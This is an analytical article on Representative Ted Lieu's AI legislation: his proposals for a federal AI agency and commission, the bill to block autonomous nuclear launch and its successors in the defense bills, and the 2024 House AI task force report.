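# Representative Ted Lieu on AI regulation, autonomous nuclear launch and the House AI task force

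## Lieu's 2023 case for a federal AI agency

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is one of the members of the US House of Representatives most closely associated with legislation on artificial intelligence. He represents the state's 36th district, which covers the South Bay, Santa Monica and much of coastal Los Angeles County. He came to the United States from Taiwan at age three, earned a computer science degree at Stanford and a law degree at Georgetown, and served as a lawyer in the Air Force. *Congressman Ted Lieu* (Selvin, 2023) traces his career from the Torrance city council through the California legislature to the House, where he has served since 2015. He sits on the Judiciary Committee, which handles copyright and policing, and the Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls; all three subjects now involve AI. On November 18, 2026, House Democrats elected him caucus chair,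 their fourth-ranking position, starting in January, according to the Daily Bruin's *Ted Lieu to become first Asian American chair of House Democratic Caucus* (2026).

Lieu took up the regulation of AI as a whole in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. In a single week he published an op-ed calling for a federal AI agency and introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written. In June he introduced a bill to create an expert commission. None of the three changed the law, partly because of how Congress works.

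### Resolutions, bills and amendments

A bill becomes law if both chambers pass it in identical form and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto. This must happen within the two-year Congress in which the bill was introduced. A simple resolution concerns only one chamber and never goes to the president. The House uses simple resolutions to set its own rules or to express an opinion. One that only expresses an opinion is called a nonbinding resolution and does not make law. An amendment changes the wording of a measure already under consideration and takes effect only if that measure does.

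Most bills die in committee for lack of attention. Each committee receives far more bills than it can pursue, and its chair, always a member of the majority party, chooses which ones get a hearing or a vote (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, 2025). In 2023 and 2024, the average House member sponsored nearly 23 bills, and the House produced less than one law for every two members, according to Volden and Wiseman's *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (2025). On their index of lawmaking success, where the average is 1.0, members of the minority party, to which Lieu belonged, scored 0.55 and members of the majority scored 1.44. Volden and Wiseman also note that members can get around the committee bottleneck by putting a bill's language into legislation that has to pass, such as the National Defense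 Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law.

### House Resolution 66

On January 26, 2023, Lieu introduced House Resolution 66, which ChatGPT had written. His office published his prompt in *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The prompt read, "You are Congressman Ted Lieu. Write a comprehensive congressional resolution generally expressing support for ..." ChatGPT's answer was 168 words long, according to Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not*. Time reported that Lieu did not need to edit it. The official print differs from the text his office released only in punctuation and similar details.

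The resolution, *Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence* (2023), opens with four "whereas" clauses. They state that AI could raise productivity and improve health care, that it is advancing rapidly, and that Congress is responsible for ensuring that it is safe, ethical and respectful of rights, with its benefits widely shared and its risks small. In the one operative sentence, the House "supports Congress focusing on AI" to achieve those goals. The text names no agency, particular use of AI or deadline. A simple resolution cannot make law, so adopting it would have bound nobody. The House never voted on it, and Congress Docket's tracker page, *Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence* (2023), lists no action after the referral to the Science Committee on the day of introduction.

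Roll Call judged the resolution indistinguishable from the work of congressional staff. The judgment is accurate but makes the program seem slightly more capable than it was, because such resolutions are formulaic and this one contains almost nothing that a reader could check. In Spectrum News' *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding of AI* (2023), David Broniatowski, who studies AI at George Washington University, said the model would state falsehoods and had no means of distinguishing them from facts, a weakness the exercise did not test. Lieu himself worried about deception, because a program that could write as him could also write as a student, and he thought teachers already had trouble telling the difference.

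### The op-ed

Lieu had argued for an agency three days before the resolution, in a New York Times piece titled *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (2023). ChatGPT wrote the opening of that too. Lieu asked it for an "attention grabbing first paragraph" on why AI needs regulation, and it produced one about autonomous weapons in the streets, biased automated decisions and devastating cyberattacks. He then told readers that ChatGPT had written the paragraph, and wrote the rest himself.

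Lieu's own list of harms is more down to earth and includes neither weapons nor cyberattacks. He calls some of the harms merely disruptive, such as essays of uncertain authorship and faked videos. Others could kill. He cites a November 2022 pile-up in San Francisco's Yerba Buena Tunnel, in which nine people were hurt after a Tesla stopped suddenly, apparently because its "full self-driving" feature malfunctioned, though he concedes that nobody had fully established the cause. He adds that social media algorithms had helped to radicalize terrorists. He gives most space to facial recognition, which is less accurate for people with darker skin and which Madison Square Garden had used to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing its owner.

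Lieu's main argument also draws on facial recognition. In 2022 he introduced a bill to regulate its use by the police. Drafting it with privacy and technology experts took him and his staff more than two years, and he expected building the support to pass it to take even longer. He argued that passing a separate law for every other application of AI would be "virtually impossible", so Congress should hand the task to an agency that employs experts, can act faster than Congress can legislate and can reverse its own mistakes. His precedent is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Congress created to regulate drugs even though their effects in millions of different bodies are complicated and poorly understood.

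Lieu proposed starting with a nonpartisan commission, because he thought a jump from "virtually zero regulation" to a whole new agency could not pass. The commission would recommend how to structure the agency, which kinds of AI it should cover (a fast autonomous car, perhaps not a smart toaster) and what standards it should apply. The standards could build on the draft AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a set of voluntary guidelines with no means of enforcement. Lieu also wanted to go slowly because many of his colleagues did not really understand what AI could do, as he said at an event that MeriTalk covered the following week.

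### The National AI Commission Act

The bill that followed on June 20, 2023, the *National AI Commission Act* (2023), is shorter and more cautious than the op-ed. It would have set up a 20-member commission in the legislative branch, with ten members from each party. The four party leaders in the House and Senate would have appointed three members each, and the president eight. To keep the parties even, four of the president's eight would have had to come from lists supplied by the opposing party's two leaders. Members would have needed a background in at least one of four fields (computer science, civil society, industry and workforce, or government), and no field could have supplied a majority.

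| Step | Deadline in the bill |
|---|---|
| Appointment of all members | 45 days after enactment |
| First meeting | 60 days after enactment |
| Interim report, with any urgent proposals | 6 months after the appointments |
| Final report, with a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework" | 6 months after the interim report |
| Follow-up report | 1 year after the final report |
| End of the commission | 30 days after the follow-up report |

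If the bill had become law on the day Lieu introduced it, the commission's final report would have been due in August 2024 and the commission would have closed by September 2025. The bill required federal agencies to answer the commission's requests but gave it no subpoena power. If the commission could not obtain testimony or documents, it could only notify the relevant congressional committees and investigators.

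In January Lieu wanted advice on how to build an agency, but by June the agency had become optional. The commission's task was to recommend "any governmental structures that may be needed", which included judging whether it was feasible to oversee powerful general-purpose systems. According to Mintz's *The National AI Commission Act* (2023), a law firm's analysis, Lieu said at a Georgetown forum two days later that leaving the agency optional was deliberate, since there were several ways to enforce an AI law. The commission was also to sort uses of AI by level of risk, an approach that Mintz traces to the European Union's AI Act.

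Leaving the question open made the bill easy to support. Lieu's first cosponsors were Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Brian Schatz of Hawaii was to introduce a companion bill in the Senate. The endorsements in *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023) came from people who wanted different things. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said a centralized authority was critical. The head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, was pleased that lawmakers would understand the technology before considering how to regulate it. Ten members eventually cosponsored the bill, five from each party, but LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) records only its introduction and referral to the Science Committee.

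The bill also had competition from Lieu's own party. On June 21, one day after it appeared, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer announced a series of expert forums on AI. Lieu said at Georgetown that Schumer had not introduced any legislation and that the plan "sounds like a commission to me". Lieu was more critical after the first forum met behind closed doors in September. He told an audience that the public had no idea what the "tech titans" had told senators, MeriTalk reported.

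### Would one agency be better?

Like Lieu, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, supported a new regulator, according to Reason. In a January 2022 poll that the AI Now Institute cites, 52 percent of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs.

Critics first disputed the premise of "virtually zero regulation". In a 2023 post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, answered talk of an unregulated "Wild West" by listing laws, agencies and court cases that already applied to AI, and suggested that some agencies might be regulating too much. Even the AI Now Institute, which wants tougher rules for the industry, notes that the Federal Trade Commission applies its powers over unfair and deceptive practices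 to AI and that the FDA has issued guidance on AI in medical devices. A new agency would therefore need a remit distinct from those of existing agencies, and might have to take over some of their work. Lieu's tunnel crash is an awkward example for his case because a federal safety regulator can already order car recalls, as he pointed out himself in *AI is already too powerful* (2026).

Thierer and Neil Chilson take this argument further in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. They argue that dozens of existing agencies have expertise in particular uses of AI, and that one body with authority over every use would regulate the whole economy, acting as a "shadow legislator" in place of Congress. Lieu never wanted to regulate every use. In September 2023 he compared AI to a large ocean that lawmakers could ignore and a small lake that they might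 need to think about. The lake held AI that could destroy the world, AI that could kill an individual and AI that harms society. But somebody has to decide what belongs in the lake, and Lieu said in the same months that he did not know how Congress would even define AI.

The main rival proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, who told Fox News that existing agencies should get the resources to regulate AI in their own sectors. The House task force that he and Lieu later led endorsed this sectoral approach in 2024. Obernolte has since conceded part of Lieu's case. He said in Nextgov's *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation* (2025) that Congress could not expect every sectoral regulator to be expert in AI. MeriTalk reported that he later proposed that a federal center for AI testing and standards build a "regulatory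 toolbox" for all of them. Sharing expertise this way addresses Lieu's point about scarce experts without creating a new regulator. It helps less with regulating a general-purpose chatbot, which gives medical, legal and financial answers from one model and belongs to no single sector. That seems the best argument for an agency, but the op-ed does not make it, even though it uses ChatGPT.

Both free-market critics and a supporter of Lieu's bill worried about capture, the tendency of regulators to end up serving the firms they regulate. Thierer and Chilson think the risk is highest in agencies that write rules for one industry, where established firms help to draft the first rules. Sarah T. Roberts, a UCLA professor who supported the bill, told Selvin she feared that even the commission would be "too beholden to industry". The bill's limit on members from each professional background was a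 partial safeguard, but it would still have allowed ten industry members out of 20. The bill also had no rule on conflicts of interest, so a computer scientist employed by an AI company could have taken one of the technical seats. When asked about the breadth of the qualifications, Lieu spoke of "a level of trust" in the president and the leaders who would choose the members.

Roberts also thought it was "so late in the game". Lieu replied that "nothing precludes us from passing regulation in the meantime", and the bill opens with a similar sense of Congress (a passage that states an opinion and creates no duty). He acted on this with bills on nuclear launch and facial recognition, and another to make federal agencies and their vendors follow NIST's guidelines. His reply is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the op-ed, where his whole case for an agency was that Congress could not deal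 with AI one use at a time. He also thought Congress could act too early, and said in September 2023 that some passage of time would help. By November 2025 he was calling it "insane" not to regulate as soon as possible, in a talk that his office summarized in *Rep Lieu TEDx Talk* (2025). There he again cited the FDA, which took its modern form in the 1930s after a medicine containing antifreeze killed more than 100 people. He used the example to argue for acting before a disaster, though in that case Congress acted only after one.

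### An op-ed submitted by an agent

In June 2025 Lieu repeated his experiment with the roles reversed. He wrote an op-ed for the Los Angeles Times himself, *AI isn't just standing by. It's doing things* (2025), and had an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, submit it. He used Operator, which OpenAI then offered as a research preview. Lieu told it to find the newspaper's submission address and requirements, write a subject line and an eye-catching pitch, attach the article and send it. He pressed "return," "monitor task" and "confirm," and the job took a few minutes, which he did not consider fast. In August 2026 he revealed that he had opened a new email account for the agent because he could not predict what it would do with the contents of his real one.

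The article that Operator delivered does not mention an AI agency. Lieu asked for a law requiring companies that deploy large language models at scale to disclose their safety tests and the results. He also asked for a House select committee on AI that could hold public hearings and put witnesses under oath. His 2026 bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems gives the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to issue orders.

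## The bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons

Two months before introducing his commission bill, Lieu proposed a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons autonomously. He introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* in the House as H.R. 2894 on April 26, 2023, together with Ken Buck and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the Senate companion, S. 1394, with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. Congress never passed the bill, but a version of the proposal appeared in the Senate's defense bill in 2026.

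### The text

Most of the bill's five pages are findings, which explain the reasons for a law but impose no requirements. The nine findings combine moral objections to autonomous weapons with evidence that the government already opposed giving them nuclear arms. They quote Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, which argued in 2021 that robots lack the compassion and judgment to treat people humanely. They also cite a treaty rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military advantage gained. A large nuclear strike ordered by a president could break that rule just as easily, so the rule is an argument against more than the autonomous launches the sponsors wanted to prevent.

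The bill's more relevant findings concern policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. In February 2023 the State Department issued a declaration urging all countries to do the same. A federal commission on AI and national security had also recommended that the United States affirm this policy publicly and seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

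The bill then states the sense of Congress that autonomous nuclear weapons outside meaningful human control cannot comply with humanitarian law, and that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

Only the bill's last section would have been legally binding. It would have barred the government from spending federal money, in any fiscal year, to use an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. The ban itself does not mention AI. It depends on what a weapon can do without an operator, so it would have covered a crude automatic trigger as well as a sophisticated model. This also meant the drafters did not have to define AI, which Lieu admitted he did not know how to do.

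Congress often controls the armed forces through its constitutional power to appropriate money. Withholding money also avoids giving the president, as commander in chief, a direct order about how to use weapons. Members filed 357 amendments to the 2024 defense spending bill, and many of the amendments listed in the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 4365* (2023) are spending bans, on subjects such as mask mandates, cluster bombs and maps that show Taiwan as part of China.

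The bill's spending ban covered the use of an autonomous launch system but not its design, purchase or testing, so the Pentagon could arguably have built one and left it switched off. The bill required no inspections, certificates from commanders or reports to Congress, and it set no penalty of its own. Nobody would pursue misspent money after an illegal nuclear launch, so the ban could have worked only beforehand, by giving military lawyers and budget officials a reason to refuse plans for such a system. That might have been enough, because connecting one to the nuclear arsenal would require the cooperation of many officials.

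### Two cases

The ban's scope depends on two definitions. The bill takes "autonomous weapons system" from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The bill uses the version of the directive in force on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not later narrow the ban by revising its policy. The bill defines "meaningful human control" as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the time, location and manner of use.

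If the military built a system to detect an incoming attack, choose targets and fire missiles on its own, the system would meet the directive's definition and fail the test of meaningful human control. Using it would be illegal even if the president had personally switched it on, because the machine would still choose the targets.

Suppose instead that an AI program analyzes satellite and radar data and sends the president a warning of incoming missiles, and the president orders a strike. The bill does not clearly cover this program. It is not an autonomous weapons system, because it does not select or engage targets, and the president controls the targets and the timing. Yet the president might have only minutes to decide and no independent way to check the warning, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war, just as a fault in the automatic system could.

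The Posture Review is broader than the bill. The Pentagon's promise covers the steps critical to "informing" a president's decision as well as those that carry it out, and early-warning analysis informs that decision. The bill quotes the promise in its findings, but its ban covers only launching and targeting. Executive Gov, a news site on government contracting, reported that the bill would codify the review, but the bill would have codified only part of it.

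Cases between these two are harder. A program might draw up a list of targets for the president to approve. The bill forbids using an autonomous weapons system to "select or engage" targets, but the directive defines such a system as one that can do both, and a planning program cannot engage them. Officers might also program a system to fire automatically at targets they had chosen years earlier. No human would control the timing, but the Pentagon could argue that the system does not select targets and so is not an autonomous weapons system.

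The bill also does not specify how much control is meaningful. It lists what a human must control, but not who that human should be, how long they need to decide or how well they must understand a machine's advice. A president who approves a computer's recommendation in 30 seconds has formal control, but the Pentagon would have judged, at least at first, whether that control was meaningful.

### Was the ban redundant?

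In the week the bill appeared, Adi Robertson of The Verge objected that Defense Department policy already banned AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, but still saw logical reasons to affirm the policy. The best argument for putting it in a statute is that a new administration can replace its predecessor's posture review without asking Congress, whereas repealing a law takes another law. In the statements that reporters quoted, though, the sponsors focused on the stakes. Lieu said that AI "can never be a substitute for human judgment" in launching nuclear weapons, and Markey told Common Dreams, a progressive news site, that humans alone should hold the power to command, control and launch them.

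The objection is correct that the bill would have had almost no immediate effect, but it does not rebut the argument about permanence. The sponsors' case is weaker because the ban would have made only part of the policy permanent, leaving out the human role in "informing" a president's decision. Markey also promised too much when he tweeted that the bill would ensure that AI never makes decisions to use deadly force, since it did not cover conventional weapons.

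In *Lawmakers introduce legislation to prevent AI from launching a nuke*, Ian Stewart, who directs the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Thalen that the risk was "generally overplayed" but that a considered approach could persuade adversaries to adopt similar policies. A law would be better evidence of American intentions than a policy document, although a foreign government could not verify that the Pentagon was obeying it. The writer Nina Schick thought the bill was an important step but wanted lawmakers to focus less on robots escaping control and more on generative AI that was already affecting hundreds of millions of people. Her criticism is less fair to Lieu than to some of his colleagues, because his op-ed that January dealt mostly with everyday harms.

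### The amendments

The House took no action on the bill after its introduction, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a tracker page from the American Institute of Physics. The page lists 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors. AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, marks the bill as defunct. Some websites wrongly say that it passed.

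Lieu meanwhile tried to attach the idea to the yearly defense bills. He changed the wording each time.

| Text | Main provision | Defines meaningful human control? | Result in the House |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 2894, April 2023 | No federal money for autonomous launch or targeting without meaningful human control | Yes | No action after introduction |
| NDAA amendment, June 2023 | The Secretary of Defense must require meaningful human control for any nuclear launch | Yes | Lieu replaced it in July |
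| NDAA amendment, July 2023 | Same duty | No | Not cleared for a vote |
| Amendment to H.R. 4365, September 2023 | No money from that year's defense spending act for a launch without meaningful human control | No | Not cleared for a vote |

The June text, an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023), was in some ways stronger than the bill because it gave a named official a duty and applied to every nuclear weapon, not only to autonomous weapons systems. It would therefore have covered the system that fires at targets chosen years earlier, because no human would control the time of use. It still did not cover AI that only analyzes warnings.

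Fox News reported that senior military leaders said they were already following the principle. It cited AI advisers at Central Command, who wanted humans to have the final say in tactical decisions. Central Command runs operations in the Middle East, not the nuclear force, so this was at best indirect evidence about nuclear launch.

On July 10 Lieu filed a revised amendment that kept the duty but deleted the definition. No reason for the change appears in the text. It may have made the amendment easier to accept, but it would also have let the Secretary of Defense decide what counted as meaningful, which would have weakened the duty. By then the amendment had ten cosponsors, four of them Republicans.

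Even with cosponsors, Lieu's amendment could reach the House floor only if the House Rules Committee allowed it. The majority party controls the committee, which decides which amendments to a major bill can come up, and members had proposed more than 1,300 to this one. The table of amendments in the committee's *H.R. 2670* (2023) lists Lieu's as "Revised". It lists the amendments that the committee cleared as "Made in Order", including some that their sponsors had also revised. The House therefore appears never to have voted on Lieu's amendment.

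Lieu tried again in September with Beyer and Buck. Their *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (2023) is a single sentence barring the use of that act's money to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It is probably so short because House rules generally forbid amendments to spending bills from changing existing law but allow them to withhold money. It would have applied to only one year's defense spending. The draft is dated September 11, twelve days after the committee's deadline, and the committee's list marks the amendment "Late" and "Submitted". Lateness alone does not explain its failure, because the committee cleared dozens of other late amendments to the same bill.

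Lieu does not appear to have reintroduced the original bill in the Congress that began in January 2025. That month he did introduce a separate bill, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, on a president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

### Section 1638

Congress did enact a provision on AI and nuclear weapons in the NDAA for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text. It begins with a sense of Congress that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and strategic communications, make planning more efficient and help to model how weapons in the stockpile work, provided that the military takes particular care. A statement of policy then declares that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and lists three: the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from command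 authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Lieu's bill contained a ban, while Section 1638 states what should not happen. The section does not withhold money, give any official a duty, or define human control or AI. But it covers some dangers that his ban did not, such as an AI system that wrongly accepts a forged launch order. It also takes a favorable position on AI in early warning, which his ban did not cover.

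*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a press release from Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, names Lieu, Markey and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, as the provision's champions in Congress, but does not describe what Lieu did. Encode said there had previously been "zero laws" on AI in nuclear weapons systems, and that the provision kept final authorization firmly under human control. The second claim is too strong, because the provision relies on the word "should". Section 1638 partly addresses the worry about changing policies, since an administration cannot repeal it alone, but an administration could ignore it without breaking any specific prohibition.

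### The 2026 proposals

Two Senate proposals in 2026 returned to an outright ban. S. 4113 would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. It would also restrict AI surveillance of people in the United States and the use of lethal force by autonomous weapons. The Secretary of Defense could not waive the nuclear ban, but could waive the limit on lethal force for up to a year at a time if extraordinary circumstances required it and the system made no more errors than trained human operators.

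The Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban in its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which it finished on June 10. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the idea to the 2023 effort by Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck. The draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is close to the second opinion in the 2023 bill's sense of Congress, which the committee turned into a proposed rule. The committee also dropped the requirement to show that a machine is an autonomous weapons system or that human control is not meaningful.

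If AI decided to launch nuclear weapons and human crews carried out the order, the Senate draft would clearly apply, but S. 4113 might not. If a president made the decision and AI carried it out, the reverse would be true. Neither wording mentions the warnings and options that inform a decision. The Senate draft also lacks the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed in a separate bill on June 2.

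For weapons in general, the committee adopted the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of meaningful human control. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's directive never clearly defined that phrase. The draft tries to make it concrete by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the military keep records of how it selected targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. Most of the language comes from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these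 technologies, so it is plainly not meant to discourage autonomous weapons.

A dispute over the Iran war then delayed the ban. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its version of the NDAA in early June after heated debates that included the war, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In July, Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill over the Trump administration's handling of the war, CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reported. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include strong AI rules in the final text. That left the lame-duck session to pass the bill, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January, when unpassed bills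 expire.

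## The House task force on AI and its 2024 report

Lieu's commission and nuclear bills never got out of committee in the Republican-controlled House. But on February 20, 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, created a bipartisan task force on AI, with Jay Obernolte as chairman and Lieu as co-chairman. The task force released its report on December 17. The report endorsed sectoral regulation by existing agencies and did not propose the federal agency that Lieu had wanted in 2023.

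### How the task force worked

Johnson and Jeffries each appointed 12 members, who together sat on 20 House committees. They ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing New York Democrat, to conservative Republicans such as Michael Cloud of Texas. Anna Eshoo, a cosponsor of Lieu's commission bill, and Don Beyer, a cosponsor of his nuclear bill, were also members. The task force consulted more than 100 experts from industry, universities, government and civil society, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Some members also gathered evidence on their own. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) notes that Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked healthcare organizations for information.

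The task force could only make recommendations, which House committees were free to ignore. Because it was not a committee itself, it could not send a bill to the House floor or subpoena a witness. Its members came from many committees, which helped a little because they could press the recommendations on colleagues who controlled legislation. In Axios' *Rep. Ted Lieu's AI plans* (2024), Lieu praised the members' questions and the witnesses but suggested that passing anything would be difficult.

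The even split between the parties also shaped the report. Lieu later told Axios that all the members had signed it (*What we're hearing House Dems on AI*, 2025). Support from both parties made it more credible than a report from one party, but it also meant leaving out or softening whatever either side would not accept.

The report has 273 pages, 15 chapters and 66 findings. Accounts differ on the number of recommendations because the report itself is inconsistent. The co-chairs' letter gives 85 and the introduction gives 89. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) repeats the figure of 89, while Kudrin and colleagues give 85. The correct number is probably 85, since the overview of recommendations also appears to list that many.

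### Sectoral regulation instead of an agency

The task force set out seven principles. Congress should check whether a problem is new to AI or whether existing law covers it. It should promote innovation, protect people from AI's risks and harms, and have the government set an example in its own use of AI. It should also keep regulation organized by sector, proceed incrementally, and keep humans at the center of AI policy. Few people would oppose most of these principles, but the sectoral and incremental ones are more contentious because they weigh against creating a single AI regulator or passing one comprehensive law.

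Arguing for sectoral regulation, Obernolte told MeriTalk that the same AI model might be unacceptably risky in a pacemaker but harmless in a video game. The FDA already regulates pacemakers and understands what can go wrong with them, so it is better placed than a general AI agency to decide whether the model is safe enough for a patient. Nextgov reported that Obernolte also wanted to give regulators shared testing tools, pools of technical staff and "regulatory sandboxes", controlled settings for testing potentially malicious AI.

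The pacemaker example suits sectoral regulation because all of the danger comes from how somebody uses the model. Other dangers come from the model itself. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would be dangerous before anyone built it into a product, and no sectoral regulator would clearly be responsible for it.

Sectoral regulation is also in tension with Lieu's 2023 op-ed, which argued that Congress could not deal with AI one use at a time. Under the task force's approach, existing agencies handle the uses they already regulate, but Congress has to fill the gaps incrementally. Lieu still supported his earlier plan when the task force started. His office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary of his positions updated that February, promoted a commission to advise on any regulatory body that might be necessary.

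When the report came out, Lieu did not mention an agency. His statement in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, published by the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, stressed how hard it was to find consensus across a wide range of political views. He also cited the pace of change in AI, admitted that "we don't know what we don't know" and called the report "only the first step". The need for consensus is a more convincing explanation for the omission than uncertainty about AI. Half the members were Republicans, and their chairman had been arguing for stronger existing agencies since 2023. Uncertainty alone would not favor Congress over an agency, and Lieu had treated it in the op-ed as a reason to create one.

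Lieu seems to have influenced the report's treatment of civil rights. Maya Wiley, who heads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and advised the task force, thanked him and Jeffries for ensuring that it properly considered civil rights. The task force recommended keeping humans involved in significant decisions, being open with people affected by AI, and giving regulators the resources to deal with discrimination. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) welcomed the report's acknowledgment of the risks of facial recognition in policing, the subject of Lieu's 2022 bill, but wanted more concrete action.

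### State laws

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which is called federal preemption. The task force described several ways to do this for AI. Congress could require uniform rules or stop states from acting for a set time. It could also set a federal floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. The task force did not choose among these options. In its chapter on preemption, it recommended only a study of the federal and state rules that apply to AI in different sectors.

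As a result, people with opposite views could both find support in the chapter. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, thought it highlighted the benefits of replacing a patchwork of state laws with one national framework. Venzke thought it showed that Congress should set minimum standards without taking away the states' power to protect people.

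Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had opposed an AI agency, liked the report's flexible approach but complained that it "completely punts" on state laws. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in May 2024, and he expected other states to follow in 2025. He warned that the resulting patchwork could make all the report's good recommendations irrelevant. He was right that the task force had avoided an urgent question, since states would keep legislating during any study. But he exaggerated the consequences, because recommendations on research funding, education and the government's own use of AI do not depend on what Colorado requires of companies. The task force might also have lost unanimous support for the report if it had taken a firm position on state laws.

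### Weapons, open models and unfinished business

The national security chapter covers the Pentagon's experiments with AI in logistics, operations and autonomous vehicles, and discusses China at length. The task force recommended more AI training at the Defense Department and closer congressional oversight of AI in national security. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the task force wanted "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, with the House Armed Services Committee leading the hearings.

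Oversight would let Congress question the Pentagon's policy, whereas Lieu's nuclear bill tried to write that policy into law. Kudrin and colleagues do not mention nuclear command in their summary of the chapter, although Congress enacted Section 1638, its policy statement on AI and nuclear weapons, in the same month.

The task force was similarly cautious about open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, which helps researchers and small companies but also criminals and foreign rivals. According to Kudrin and colleagues, the task force did not conclude that restrictions were appropriate but left room for them later. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, praised the task force's support for open source and its preference for addressing demonstrable harms over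 speculative ones. But a developer cannot recall weights that other people have already copied, so a restriction imposed after a harm is demonstrated could only cover new models.

The task force postponed other subjects more openly, listing them in an appendix as areas for future exploration. Another appendix discusses the difficulty of defining AI, which had also troubled Lieu. Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty, was surprised to find antitrust and competition policy on the list of future areas, given how few firms control the chips, data and computing power that AI needs. She was also disappointed with the chapter on intellectual property. The task force largely refrained from recommending legislation on AI and copyright because courts were still hearing the main cases. Radsch objected that waiting years for the courts would let an industry "based on theft"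 establish itself.

### Restraint or delay?

Supporters of light regulation mostly praised the report for its restraint. Castro said it outlined precisely what to regulate, who should do it and how, and he was glad that it proposed no sweeping mandates. Chilson liked its rejection of "AI doom" scenarios and its call for industry-led testing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) that the findings closely matched its own call for a sector-specific, risk-based approach. Castro's praise for the report's precision is too generous, because the task force mostly explained the choices on state laws, open models and copyright without making them.

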